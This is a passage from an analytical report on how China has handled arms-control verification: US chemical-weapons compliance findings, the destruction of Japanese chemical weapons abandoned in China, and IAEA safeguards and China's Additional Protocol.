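| 2024 | The United States cannot certify China's compliance (a position it first took in 2021), because of research on drugs and toxins |

The 2003 accusation was the most serious, and there is very little public evidence for it. The Arms Control Association quotes the claim that China had an "advanced" research and development programme, and NTI quotes a fuller version, but neither supports it with a site, a chemical or a document. Two years later the US government no longer claimed to know that China was doing offensive research.

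In 2005 the remaining claim was that China kept the capacity to turn civil industry to weapons production. In its 2011 report, the State Department explains how it judges such cases without direct evidence of intent. It considers a country's history and declarations, whether there is a commercial need for the chemicals, and whether a plant uses methods that make no sense for peaceful production. These criteria are reasonable, but a strange and wasteful plant may just be badly planned.

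The 2011 finding is the strongest evidence in China's favour because it came from a rival. The department concluded that China had fully declared its past activities, including what it had made and what it had done with the agents. It did not publish why it had changed its assessment. Unless it later learned something it has kept secret, the undeclared production sites and stockpile described in the 2003 report probably did not exist.

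The department's one remaining doubt concerned a possible transfer of chemical agents to another country. China had not provided information on it, and the department thought it was unlikely to do so. The public report does not name the country or give a date. A transfer since 1946 would belong in the declaration, so this open question casts some doubt on the finding that China had declared everything. China's silence counts slightly against it, but there is no public evidence that the transfer took place.

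### The spill of nitrogen mustard

The most concrete American complaint concerns a spill of nitrogen mustard 2, or HN2, at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory that China had never declared. HN2 is a Schedule 1 blister agent, but it can also form when factories make certain medicines, and they use it up in the next step. The convention's members decided in 2005 that such production counts for declarations if the chemical is stable enough to be separated, even if nobody separates it.

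The State Department wrote that China "may have obligations" to declare the factory. The caution makes sense, because very small quantities do not have to be declared and the department gave no figure for how much the factory made. The department did not name the factory or report any answer from China, though it said talks would continue. The complaint had disappeared by 2012, with no public explanation.

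Denmark had a similar problem at about the same time. While preparing its declaration for 2009, the government found that a company making a painkiller for children with cancer had produced more than 10 kilograms of HN2 in a vessel larger than 100 litres. On a strict reading, this made the factory a chemical weapons production facility. Denmark itself reported this to the OPCW in May 2010 and stopped production, and the State Department praised its openness.

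The Danish case shows how easily a well-meaning government can overlook a chemical that exists only in the middle of a process. If China was required to declare its factory, its declaration was incomplete, probably because of a gap in its supervision of industry. However, Denmark found and reported its own mistake, whereas the Chinese case became known through a spill.

### Research on drugs and toxins

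The United States is now concerned about military research on pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs that could incapacitate or kill people if released into the air. The best-known example is fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. Russian special forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a hostage crisis in a theatre in 2002, as Russia's health minister acknowledged.

The State Department's 2024 report offers two pieces of evidence. Scientists at a Chinese military research institute have "expressed interest in military applications" of such drugs, and other Chinese organisations carry out or direct military research on animal venoms and marine toxins, which also raises questions under the Biological Weapons Convention. The report does not claim that China has produced or tested a weapon. By contrast, it cites leaked documents about Iran that describe the production and testing of prototype grenades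 for spreading an anaesthetic. The public evidence on China supports only suspicion, though the classified version of the report may contain more.

The finding matches this evidence fairly well. In 2024 the United States certified Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria as non-compliant and put China alone in the category of countries it could not certify. The April 2025 edition repeated the concern. The Washington Times (2025) reported it as a finding that China "appears to be violating" the convention, a stronger charge than the State Department had made a year earlier.

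In November 2023, American officials raised with China its possible development of fentanyl aerosols. China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. That may be true, but it does not address the American evidence, which concerned military scientists.

China also defends the legality of using such chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement, one of the purposes for which the convention permits toxic chemicals. China opposed the decision, arguing in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that states may choose their own methods of law enforcement as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose. China can defend the right to use these chemicals without using them, but its position makes the assurance about fentanyl less comforting.

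China says it opposes the research, development and use of chemical weapons by anyone under any circumstances. In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the OPCW was becoming politicised and that members were too quick to call votes instead of seeking consensus.

China's declarations can do little to settle this question. Fentanyl is not in any of the three schedules, so a laboratory that studies small amounts of it has nothing to report under the rules for industry. China would have to declare a laboratory that it used mainly to develop chemical weapons, but no government is likely to declare a laboratory whose purpose is illegal.

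### Why nobody has settled the dispute

Routine inspectors can check the two laboratories at the Institute of Chemical Defence but could not have gone to the undeclared factory where the HN2 spilled. A challenge inspection could go to any of the sites that concern the United States, but nobody requested one in the convention's first 24 years or in 2024, according to the OPCW. Its staff still practise for one, including how to negotiate access and interview witnesses. In July 2025 the OPCW reported to members on its preparations in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

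The American government's stated policy is to try diplomacy first in most cases and to keep challenge inspections in reserve. It discussed its concerns with Chinese officials in Washington in November 2023. It may also be avoiding a challenge inspection because a request would have to name a place, which could reveal how American intelligence learned of it, and because an inspection that found nothing would be a political victory for China.

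The lack of a US request for an inspection is weak evidence of China's innocence or guilt, because Washington's treatment of other countries suggests that it doesn't always request one even when it has a good case. The State Department is certain that Burma failed to declare a former mustard factory near the town of Tonbo, where most of the original buildings still stand, but nobody has requested a challenge inspection there. When the United States determined in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons, it responded with sanctions, as Bruce (2025) reported on the department's behalf in *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*.

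Other kinds of investigation would need the support of the convention's members, and China has resisted giving the OPCW a wider role. In June 2018, China and 23 other states voted against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China's foreign ministry says that the team has no basis in the convention, and that China voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row because it included money for such work.

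Syria is also the best example of what a determined investigation can find. Under questioning by a special OPCW team, its government amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and six chemical warfare agents. Even so, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised since 2014 were still open at the end of 2024. Inspectors had the right to enter every room at a research centre in Barzah, and in November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical there. Six years later, the OPCW still lacked the information it needed to close the matter.

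## Chemical weapons Japan left in China

China declared no chemical weapons of its own in 1997, but it declared weapons that the Japanese army had left behind in 1945. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines abandoned chemical weapons as those that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023) says the Japanese weapons have been found in more than 120 places across 18 provinces and regions and have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war. Nearly a quarter of the OPCW inspections China had received by April 2023 were of these weapons, and the main purpose of these inspections is to check on Japan.

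### Who has to do what

Because Japan abandoned the weapons, it must pay for their destruction and supply the experts, equipment and plants, while China owes only "appropriate cooperation". Both countries had to include the weapons they knew of in their initial declarations. A state that finds more has 180 days to send the OPCW what it knows, according to the organisation's declaration handbook (OPCW (2008)). The treaty annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires this information to include the weapons' location, type, quantity and condition as far as possible. OPCW inspectors then visit and, if necessary, establish which country the weapons came from.

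Japanese teams have surveyed sites in China since 1991, according to FAS's *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999). In the memorandum of July 1999, Japan acknowledged its duty to destroy the weapons. The two governments signed another memorandum in April 2012 for the remaining work. China agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese soil, which Shen calls an enormous concession in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2026). It was also the practical choice, since the alternative was to carry a vast number of corroded shells across the sea.

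In practice, Japan and China share the work more than the treaty suggests. Japan pays the Chinese government for labour and support, and a Chinese office hires the contractors under Chinese law. Japan's outside auditors therefore see little of the contracts, as one member of a Japanese expert panel complained in June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議* (2026). At some sites, Chinese crews now dig without Japanese staff present. For one of these sites, Yichun in the north-east, the crews gathered 32 amphibious excavators from all over China.

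### One shell from Mudanjiang

In Japan's 2022 fiscal year, which ran from April 2022 to March 2023, China reported finding shells at Mudanjiang, a city in Heilongjiang province. A team sent by Japan's foreign ministry confirmed that they included Japanese chemical weapons. Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the recovery and destruction, began digging in July 2023. By March 2026 it had recovered 21,375 items there, more than 1,000 of them from a single plot 20 metres square, according to its *各地発掘・回収事業* (2026). The site accounts for about a quarter of everything recovered outside Haerbaling, the largest burial site.

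Workers in protective suits lift a shell out of the ground and test it for leaking agent. If they detect a leak, they wrap the shell in plaster bandage. Specialists examine its exterior to decide whether it is a Japanese chemical weapon. It then goes into a storehouse, and Japan declares it to the OPCW.

In July and September 2025, convoys took shells from Mudanjiang to Haerbaling, in the neighbouring province of Jilin, as Japan's Cabinet Office records in *移動式処理事業等* (2026). One of the plants there heats shells until they explode inside a sealed chamber. The remaining ash and metal also need permanent disposal. Japan has sent about 20 tonnes of such waste from Nanjing to Germany as a trial, but the governments have not decided what to do with the rest.

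OPCW inspectors check the work at intervals. They made 14 on-site inspections of these facilities in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). During the pandemic, China and the OPCW also used remote inspections.

This procedure is an unusually good test of whether China's reports are correct. Japan examines every find and has a financial reason to reject doubtful ones, because each shell it accepts adds to its costs. When Japan confirms a Chinese report, outsiders can therefore be fairly sure it was right.

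It is harder to tell whether China reports everything it knows. At Liaoyuan, in Jilin, somebody mixed 74 tonnes of chemical agent with lime and stored it in two underground tanks in the early 1970s, long after the Japanese army had left. The OPCW received a declaration only after a Japanese survey in fiscal 2011, 14 years after the convention took effect. Some people in China must have known about the tanks when they were filled. Local officials may have forgotten them or never told Beijing, so the delay does not prove concealment, but it was long given that China had every reason to report the tanks.

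### The deadlines

The convention gave Japan until April 2007 to destroy the weapons. China counts four missed deadlines, in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. Each time, the OPCW's Executive Council, which supervises the work, approved more time or a new plan. China and Japan submitted the last two plans jointly.

The current plan, the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), sets a date for each group of sites. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the status as of June 2026 in *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (2026).

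| Place | Target in the 2022 plan | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Haerbaling | Destroy everything by the end of 2027 | Digging due to end in September 2027, destruction in November |
| Harbin | Finish by the end of 2027 | New mobile unit due to start in late 2026 |
| Wuhan | Finish by the end of 2024 | Finished in fiscal 2025 |
| Xinzhou | Finish by the end of 2025 | No land available; work moved to Taiyuan, due to finish in 2027 |
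| Liaoyuan | Choose the technology by the end of 2024; start destruction in early 2026 | Technology chosen in December 2024; start missed; trial run of recovery equipment due in 2026 and full recovery from 2027 |
| Mudanjiang, Yichun, Dunhua | Best efforts to finish digging by the end of 2025 | Digging continues |
| Jiamusi, Shangzhi, Hunchun | Agree a longer-term plan by the end of 2023 | Agreed in May 2026 |

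Most of the intermediate dates have slipped, though some of the delays affect few weapons. The Taiyuan site, for example, is to handle only 341 items. The biggest job, at Haerbaling, is still on schedule. In fiscal 2025 crews there dug up 27,369 items and the plants destroyed 30,757, both records. At the same pace, they could dig up roughly 44,000 more between April 2026 and September 2027. That would finish the digging only if Haerbaling held no more than about 145,000 items in all.

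The 2027 deadline covers the weapons at Haerbaling and those elsewhere that Japan had declared by the end of 2022. It does not cover shells that crews have dug up at other places since then, including all of those from Mudanjiang. Japan could therefore meet the deadline with thousands of shells still in storage and an unknown number in the ground.

### Counting what is in the ground

Japan had destroyed about 46,000 items by the spring of 2017. By the end of February 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 183,133 items it had declared, or about 82 per cent, according to *Statement*, Japan's address to the Executive Council (Michii, 2026).

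| Date | Recovered or declared | Destroyed | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2017 | 56,147 | 45,624 | 81% |
| End of August 2025 | 163,714 | 133,659 | 82% |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 82% |
| End of March 2026 | 183,241 | 149,378 | 82% |

The August figures come from a statement the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands published, and the figures for both Marches come from the Cabinet Office. The number destroyed did not change in March 2026 because the Haerbaling plants normally run from April to December. The number will have risen during the 2026 season.

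The share of weapons destroyed has hardly changed in nine years, although the number destroyed has more than tripled, because crews kept finding weapons about as fast as the plants could destroy them. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how close the work is to finished. Destruction has sped up, however, and more than half of it took place in the three years to March 2026, after a large new plant opened at Haerbaling in October 2022.

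The declared total includes only weapons that people have dug up and identified. Separate estimates of what remains underground have fallen considerably. In December 1999, Japan estimated from joint surveys with China that there were about 700,000 abandoned weapons in the whole country, according to FAS's *Budget for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1999). By 2017 the usual figure for Haerbaling was 330,000, which the OPCW left out of its count of declared items (OPCW (2017)).

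As crews emptied the pits, Japan lowered its estimate for Haerbaling to somewhat more than 100,000, as Japan's Cabinet Office explains in *ハルバ嶺事業* (2026). Crews had removed 100,163 by March 2026. The number of buried weapons declared to the OPCW is still 300,000 to 400,000, which is too high by a factor of two or more if Japan's estimate is right. The declaration is most likely wrong because nobody could count shells underground, so it would be unfair to treat the error as dishonesty by either government.

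### Two accounts of the delay

China blames Japan for the delays. In its 2023 position paper, it complained that Japan had given the work too little attention and money, provided poor information on burial sites, made slow progress on underwater recovery and failed to deal with contaminated soil. In March 2026 Shen told the Executive Council that the root cause was Japan's "improper historical attitude" and its inadequate commitment and resources. In late November a defence ministry spokesman accused Japan of using pretexts to delay, according to People's Daily's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

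The early history supports much of this. Japan did not start destroying the weapons until October 2010, more than three years after its original deadline for finishing. Before that fiscal year, it had never spent more than 12 billion yen a year on the project.

China's recent complaints about money are less convincing. In November 2025 its delegate Wang Daxue criticised a Japanese progress report that showed spending down 6.8 per cent in 2025, according to the Gansu provincial government's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*. But Japan's Cabinet Office has since recorded a rise from 49.3 billion yen in fiscal 2024 to 58.1 billion in fiscal 2025, the highest figure yet. The 6.8 per cent fall cannot describe actual spending for the full fiscal year, which still had four months left in November. It may refer to the budget or to a different period.

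A year later, the Chinese delegation said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent in 2026, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (People's Daily, 2026). Japanese officials had told the expert panel in June that the budget was growing every year. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the accounts for fiscal 2026 will be better evidence than either.

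Japan stresses the physical difficulty of recovering the weapons. At Jiamusi, shells lie on the bed of the Songhua, a fast river up to 700 metres wide where divers can see only a few centimetres. Ice and summer floods limit the working season to little more than three months. At Yichun, the weapons are under 8 to 10 metres of mining waste behind a dam. The likely burial area at Dunhua grew from 3.5 hectares to 25 after a survey, and now includes part of a village. The pandemic also stopped all recovery and destruction in fiscal 2020.

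On 26 May 2026, agent leaked from a corroded shell at Haerbaling and injured workers. Two Japanese went to hospital and returned to Japan three days later with injuries that were not life-threatening, as CBW Magazine (2026) reports. According to officials quoted in the Cabinet Office minutes, traces of agent probably reached the workers' skin as they took off their suits. The detector had not reacted, so they did not wash thoroughly. Japan held new safety training in early June. The accident is a good reason not to demand a much faster pace from crews already working at record speed, though it does not excuse the lost years before 2010.

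Some of the delay also comes from problems in China, such as the failure to find land at Xinzhou. A member of the Japanese panel attributed other delays to circumstances in China. But after China reported shells under a farm track at Beian in fiscal 2023, Japan did not confirm them until fiscal 2025 and planned to start digging only in October 2026.

Each government also thinks the other is holding back information. China says that Japan has never supplied full details of where its army buried the weapons, and the 2022 plan requires Japan to keep collecting and sharing information. A former head of the Japanese project told the June panel that China must know more about its own territory, but had seldom answered his requests. Both complaints could be justified, since wartime records are most likely to be in Japan and reports of later finds in China. Neither government has published enough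 to show whether they are.

### What China gains from the inspectors

The weapons are evidence of a Japanese crime, and the OPCW's attention puts pressure on Japan to pay for removing them. China wanted this from the start. According to the chair of the Japanese panel, it refused to join the convention unless the weapons at Haerbaling were dealt with.

China now invites foreign officials to see the sites. In 2013 it and Japan jointly invited the Executive Council, according to an OPCW report. The leader of the 2017 delegation praised the cooperation between the two countries. The seventh visit began on 31 August 2026 and coincided with China's annual commemoration of victory over Japan. It took the OPCW's Director-General and envoys from 12 countries to three places in Jilin, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026). Afterward, China's foreign ministry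 said the guests supported the OPCW in urging Japan to finish destroying the weapons without further delay, according to People's Daily's *Japan urged to thoroughly destroy its chemical weapons abandoned in China* (2026).

At the OPCW's conference that November, China held an event on the weapons for more than 100 representatives of over 40 countries. Its ambassador presented a "responsibility list" for Japan, and the delegation showed a documentary at the conference (Shao 2026, *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器*).

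China's requests to the OPCW reflect the same interest. For the May 2023 review conference, it asked the organisation to maintain its resources for verifying the destruction of Japanese weapons and, in a paper on industry, asked for fewer repeat visits to a class of chemical plants that includes its own. In March 2026 it called for stronger monitoring of the Japanese work while objecting to the OPCW's power to identify who had used chemical weapons. China could fairly reply that real weapons deserve more attention than flame retardants, but it still asks for more inspection where the findings count against another state and less where they might count against China.

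During the pandemic, Japanese crews were back at work at Haerbaling in fiscal 2021, while China seems to have received almost no industry inspections in 2020 and 2021. China may have favored the work it wanted done, but quarantine rules could also explain the difference, since a long quarantine is tolerable for a crew that stays for months but makes little sense for an inspector who visits a factory for a day.

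China's armed forces also take part in the arrangements. In September 2022, an official from the arms control office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the military, joined a virtual visit for OPCW envoys, including those of the United States and Germany (China's Foreign Ministry, 2022). Chinese military officials can evidently work with foreign inspectors, but this does not mean that inspectors have seen anything the military wanted to hide. The Cabinet Office describes shells under a road and in a heap of gravel, and does not describe any dig site as a working Chinese base.

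The record suggests that China can host foreigners on difficult, long-running technical work, even during a political crisis. Relations with Japan worsened sharply in November 2025, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, yet Japanese officials reported in June 2026 that the work was advancing and that officials from both countries were still in close contact. One panel member cynically suggested that this was because almost all the project's benefits now go to China. That is probably too harsh, since Japan also has a treaty duty to fulfil, but it plausibly explains why China has kept the sites open.

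None of this shows how China would respond if access threatened one of its own secrets. A find of Japanese shells inside an active missile base would be a better test, especially if China reported it promptly and let both Japan and the OPCW examine it. So would a find of shells that might turn out to be Chinese. Until such a case becomes known, a forecaster should not count the inspections of Japanese weapons when predicting how China would respond to inspections it saw as damaging to its interests.

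## IAEA safeguards on facilities China chooses to offer

By April 2026 China had offered 30 nuclear facilities for IAEA safeguards. In 2022 the agency applied safeguards at only two facilities there. No public evidence suggests that China turned inspectors away from the others. The IAEA selects very few facilities in any nuclear-weapon state, because safeguards serve a different purpose there than elsewhere.

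### Why inspect a country that already has the bomb

In a state without nuclear weapons, inspectors look for signs that the government has secretly diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. China already has nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not prohibit it from making material for more. If a Chinese power station supplied the weapons programme, that would not in itself break the treaty.

The five nuclear-weapon states accepted some safeguards anyway, partly to reassure other countries' nuclear industries. The American agreement of 1977, quoted in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), was meant to show that safeguards would not put countries without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage. China announced in 1985 that it would volunteer civil facilities, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The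 preamble to China's agreement with the IAEA states that its objective is "necessarily" different from that of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. It also discourages the IAEA from spending more on China than this objective requires.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists three factors in choosing one facility over another: whether another agreement obliges the state to accept safeguards there, whether inspectors could gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save money in the country that receives it. The list does not include the risk that a facility might serve a weapons programme.

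### One reactor under the agreement

One facility the IAEA selected is China's demonstration high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, on the coast of Shandong province. China's latest report to the other NPT members, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), describes the case. The safeguards agreement, published in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), governs the steps before and after such a selection.

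Under Article 1 of its safeguards agreement, China gives the IAEA a list of the peaceful facilities it is willing to open to inspection, and can add or remove facilities as it sees fit. Under Article 2, the IAEA selects facilities from the list and notifies China. A facility counts as selected once China receives the notice. China cannot veto a selection, but it can remove the facility from the list afterwards.

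China then has to send design information (Articles 42 to 45), including the reactor's capacity, its layout and the places where nuclear material enters, is kept and leaves. If China considers some drawings especially sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to study them in China so that it doesn't have to hand them over. Inspectors may visit to check the design. China and the IAEA should try to agree on detailed arrangements for the facility within 90 days of its selection.

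Articles 57 to 67 govern the accounting reports. If the IAEA selected a reactor on 10 March, China would have until 30 April to report all the nuclear material there as of 31 March. It would then report each month's changes, such as deliveries of fresh fuel, within 30 days of the end of the month.

After the operator counts the physical stock, China also has 30 days to send a balance. This starts with the opening stock, adds what arrived or what the reactor produced, subtracts what left or was used up, and compares the result with the count. If the books show 1,000 kilograms of uranium and the count finds 998, the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing two kilograms.

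Articles 68 to 82 govern inspections. In a routine inspection, inspectors may examine the accounting records, measure the material and use cameras or seals, but only at points in the facility that both sides have agreed on in advance. For a reactor with more than a small amount of material, routine inspections are limited to one-sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days, a year, which is enough, for example, for two inspectors to make ten visits of two and a half days each. Inspectors normally give a week's notice, though they can make some visits without warning.

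The IAEA can carry out a special inspection if China's explanations do not satisfy it. Inspectors need China's consent to see places outside the agreed points. If China refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and in an urgent case the board can call on China to act at once.

Each inspector also needs China's approval, which China can later withdraw. Other states have similar powers, and some have used them to hamper inspections. When Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors in 2023, the IAEA complained publicly that this had seriously affected its work. It made no such complaint about China, which is mild evidence that China has let inspectors do their job at the selected facilities.

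The gas-cooled reactor needed more than these standard procedures because of its fuel. In most power reactors, inspectors can count long fuel assemblies that carry serial numbers, and the core stays closed between refuellings. The Chinese reactor's fuel comes in graphite balls about the size of tennis balls. It holds hundreds of thousands of them, and operators add and remove them while it runs. Inspectors cannot identify and check every ball, so they need another way to establish that none has gone missing.

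China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China and the IAEA jointly developed a safeguards method for the new reactor and that this contributed "significantly" to the agency's capabilities, but it gives no details of the method. The claim is plausible, because the IAEA would need a similar method in any country without nuclear weapons that bought such a reactor. China also benefits, because foreign buyers will find it easier to import a design that inspectors already know how to inspect.

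The case is the best evidence in this part of the record that China can work with inspectors on a new and difficult technology early enough to shape the inspections. It is also a favourable case, because the reactor is a civil one that China would like foreigners to see.

### How China can take material back

China can end safeguards on a selected facility by removing the whole facility from the list (Article 34), or it can keep the facility on the list and withdraw some of the material (Articles 12 and 35). In both cases it must tell the IAEA the date and the quantity and composition of the material. It must do so in advance except in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. China can also leave the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

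These articles place no condition on what China does with the material afterwards. A supplier country may have required peaceful use when it sold China the uranium, and Article 22 lets the IAEA carry out safeguards that such a sale requires. Even then, China can ask the agency to safeguard other material of the same quantity and composition instead.

States do sometimes withdraw nuclear material from the selected facilities. The IAEA's conclusions for 2019 listed France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as having made no such withdrawals, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*. That leaves China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that withdrew material that year. For 2023, the IAEA listed only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which implies that both China and the United States withdrew material.

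The withdrawals are most likely ordinary business. One of the selected Chinese facilities is an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the type of uranium that reactors can burn. The enriched uranium then goes to a fuel factory. If the IAEA has not selected that factory, China has to withdraw the uranium from safeguards to use it. This explanation is incomplete, because France and the United Kingdom also had enrichment plants under safeguards in 2019 and withdrew nothing. Their agreements may work differently, or their uranium may have gone elsewhere.

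A secret withdrawal would breach the agreement. If the IAEA's board concluded that the agency could no longer verify the material, and China did not correct this within a reasonable time, the board could report the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA found no sign of an undeclared withdrawal in any of the five states for 2023. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes the agency's conclusion for 2024 that the material either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way the agreements allow. That conclusion would still hold if China had used all the material it withdrew in warheads, provided it had given notice.

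### Thirty facilities offered, two selected

China's list of facilities offered for safeguards has grown from nine in 2004 to 30 in 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it includes pressurised water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), a heavy water reactor, research reactors, the gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line.

At the end of 2025 China had 59 power units in operation. The 30 facilities it has offered are not directly comparable with that total, because some are not power reactors and one facility may contain several units. For example, China lists "a heavy water reactor" but has two heavy water power units, both at Qinshan. It may count the pair as one facility, or it may have offered only one of them. Without the facilities' names, outsiders cannot work out what share of China's nuclear industry is on the list.

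The number of selected facilities is more informative. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the IAEA's annual report for 2019 listed three Chinese facilities under safeguards or containing safeguarded material: a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. A later edition from Hiroshima for Global Peace found that only the power reactor and the enrichment plant remained by 2022. These summaries do not name the power reactor, so it is unclear whether it is the gas-cooled one.

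They also don't explain what happened to the research reactor. China could have removed it from its list, but the IAEA can also drop a facility that no longer interests it. Knowing which happened would help a great deal in judging China's openness.

The IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five nuclear-weapon states in 2023, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency gives the same total for 2024. The 2022 breakdown also totals ten, so China probably still had about two, although one state could have gained a facility while another lost one. Worldwide, inspectors covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The five states therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the places under safeguards.

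China should not take the blame for this. The IAEA notes that its funding has not kept pace with the amount of material and number of facilities it must cover, and it would make little sense to spend much of that funding checking whether a nuclear-weapon state is building nuclear weapons.

The figure of 30 is also less impressive than it seems. China sends accounting reports only for the facilities the IAEA selects, and the agreement doesn't require reports or inspections for the others on its list. Offering a facility carries only a small risk that the IAEA will select it, and China can remove the facility if its selection proves awkward. Under a compute agreement on these terms, China could list many data centres and have hardly any of them inspected.

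The public cannot judge how well China has kept its accounts, even at the two facilities. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in nuclear-weapon states. Article 5 of China's agreement also bars the agency from publishing what it learns, except for summary information on the nuclear material, which it can publish only with the board's approval and China's consent. If China filed its monthly reports late or had to correct them often, outsiders would probably never know. The IAEA's yearly conclusion suggests that any such problems were not serious enough to prevent it from verifying the material.

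### What China has not named

The published facility types do not include fast reactors or plants for reprocessing used fuel, the civil facilities that worry foreign governments most. China has built two fast reactors at Xiapu, in Fujian province, and outsiders disagree about whether they also have a military purpose. It has been building reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in Gansu province.

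These sites are very probably not on the full list. China's report names even a single fuel production line and gives the gas-cooled reactor its own passage. The report was meant to show China's openness, so China would have had strong reason to mention its most controversial civil reactors if it had offered them. Their omission is not proof, because the report introduces the types of facility with the word "including".

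China is entitled to leave facilities off the list it offers for IAEA safeguards, but the omissions limit how much can be learned from the list. A power reactor that sells electricity to the grid is an unlikely place for secret activity, and a government that wanted to appear open without revealing much would offer that kind of facility first. The list includes only one of China's several enrichment plants.

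Cost could also explain part of the pattern, because reprocessing plants take far more work to inspect than reactors. For a plant that handles plutonium, the agreement sets the yearly maximum at

30 × √E inspector-days,

where E is the number of kilograms of plutonium in stock or passing through in a year, whichever is greater. The maximum can never fall below 450 days. A plant that separated a tonne of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 950 inspector-days, which is 19 times the maximum for a reactor. The IAEA might well decline to spend that much in China.

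This is a reason for the IAEA not to select such a plant, but it would not have stopped China from offering one. France has a reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, so a nuclear-weapon state can accept them at this kind of site. Adding the Gansu plants or the Xiapu reactors to China's list, even if the IAEA never selected them, would be much better evidence of openness than adding another ten ordinary power stations.

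### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find secret nuclear work. A state that adopts the full model reports on its nuclear fuel research, its uranium mines, its factories for specialised nuclear equipment and every building on its nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can also make "complementary access" visits to check these reports and look for undeclared activities.

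China's protocol contains much less. Uribe and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compared the protocols of all five nuclear-weapon states article by article and found that China reports only on activities it carries out for or with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Their employer had an interest in the comparison, but the texts are public and the differences are easy to check.

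Within that limit, the protocol covers the manufacture of specialised nuclear equipment, uranium mining, material not yet pure enough for fuel, small amounts of material exempt from safeguards, certain nuclear waste, equipment exports and long-term plans for nuclear fuel. It leaves out state-funded research, information on how facilities operate and descriptions of the buildings on nuclear sites. It also leaves out the clause under which the IAEA could ask China to confirm imports of specialised equipment. China provides information on research outside state control only if the IAEA asks for it and a country without nuclear weapons takes part in the research.

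If a Chinese company exports a reactor component on the protocol's list to a country without nuclear weapons, China must report the sale. It does not have to report the same company's sale of an identical component to a reactor in Fujian.

China also dropped all six articles on access and environmental sampling, so the protocol gives inspectors no right to visit sites in China, whether or not China has reported them.

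China often points out, correctly, that it was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* give the date as 28 March 2002, more than two years before the British and French protocols entered into force. Uribe and colleagues give two dates for Russia's protocol, February 2000 and October 2007. The earlier date would put Russia ahead of China, but it is probably an error, because the official text of Russia's protocol dates from October 2007.

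Being first means little, though, because the protocols differ so much. The United States did not bring its protocol into force until January 2009, and Uribe and colleagues suggest that it may have needed the time to prepare its laboratories for visits. China had no visits to prepare for and few domestic activities to report, yet its protocol still took more than three years to go from signature to entry into force. China deserves some credit for acting before the others when nothing obliged it to, but the early date is not evidence that it accepts intrusive inspection.

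The protocol is still useful because, when China exports nuclear equipment, the IAEA can compare China's report with the buyer's. Uribe and colleagues think the information often repeats what the buyer has already reported, and that China's show of cooperation matters more than the data. They may be too dismissive, because China's report is most useful when the buyer has left the purchase out of its own. It could then expose the buyer's secret programme, though it would reveal nothing about China's.

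### The other four nuclear-weapon states

The five states differ in which facilities they offer as well as in their protocols. Under their agreements, the United States and the United Kingdom let the IAEA select any of their civil facilities except those they exclude for national security reasons. China, France and Russia each choose which facilities to offer. The table combines these terms with the selected facilities that Hiroshima for Global Peace lists for 2022 and the comparison of protocols by Uribe and colleagues.

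| State | Facilities offered | Facilities selected, 2022 | Scope of the Additional Protocol | Security exclusion in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 that it has designated (2026) | 2: power reactor, enrichment plant | Work with countries without nuclear weapons; no visits | None |
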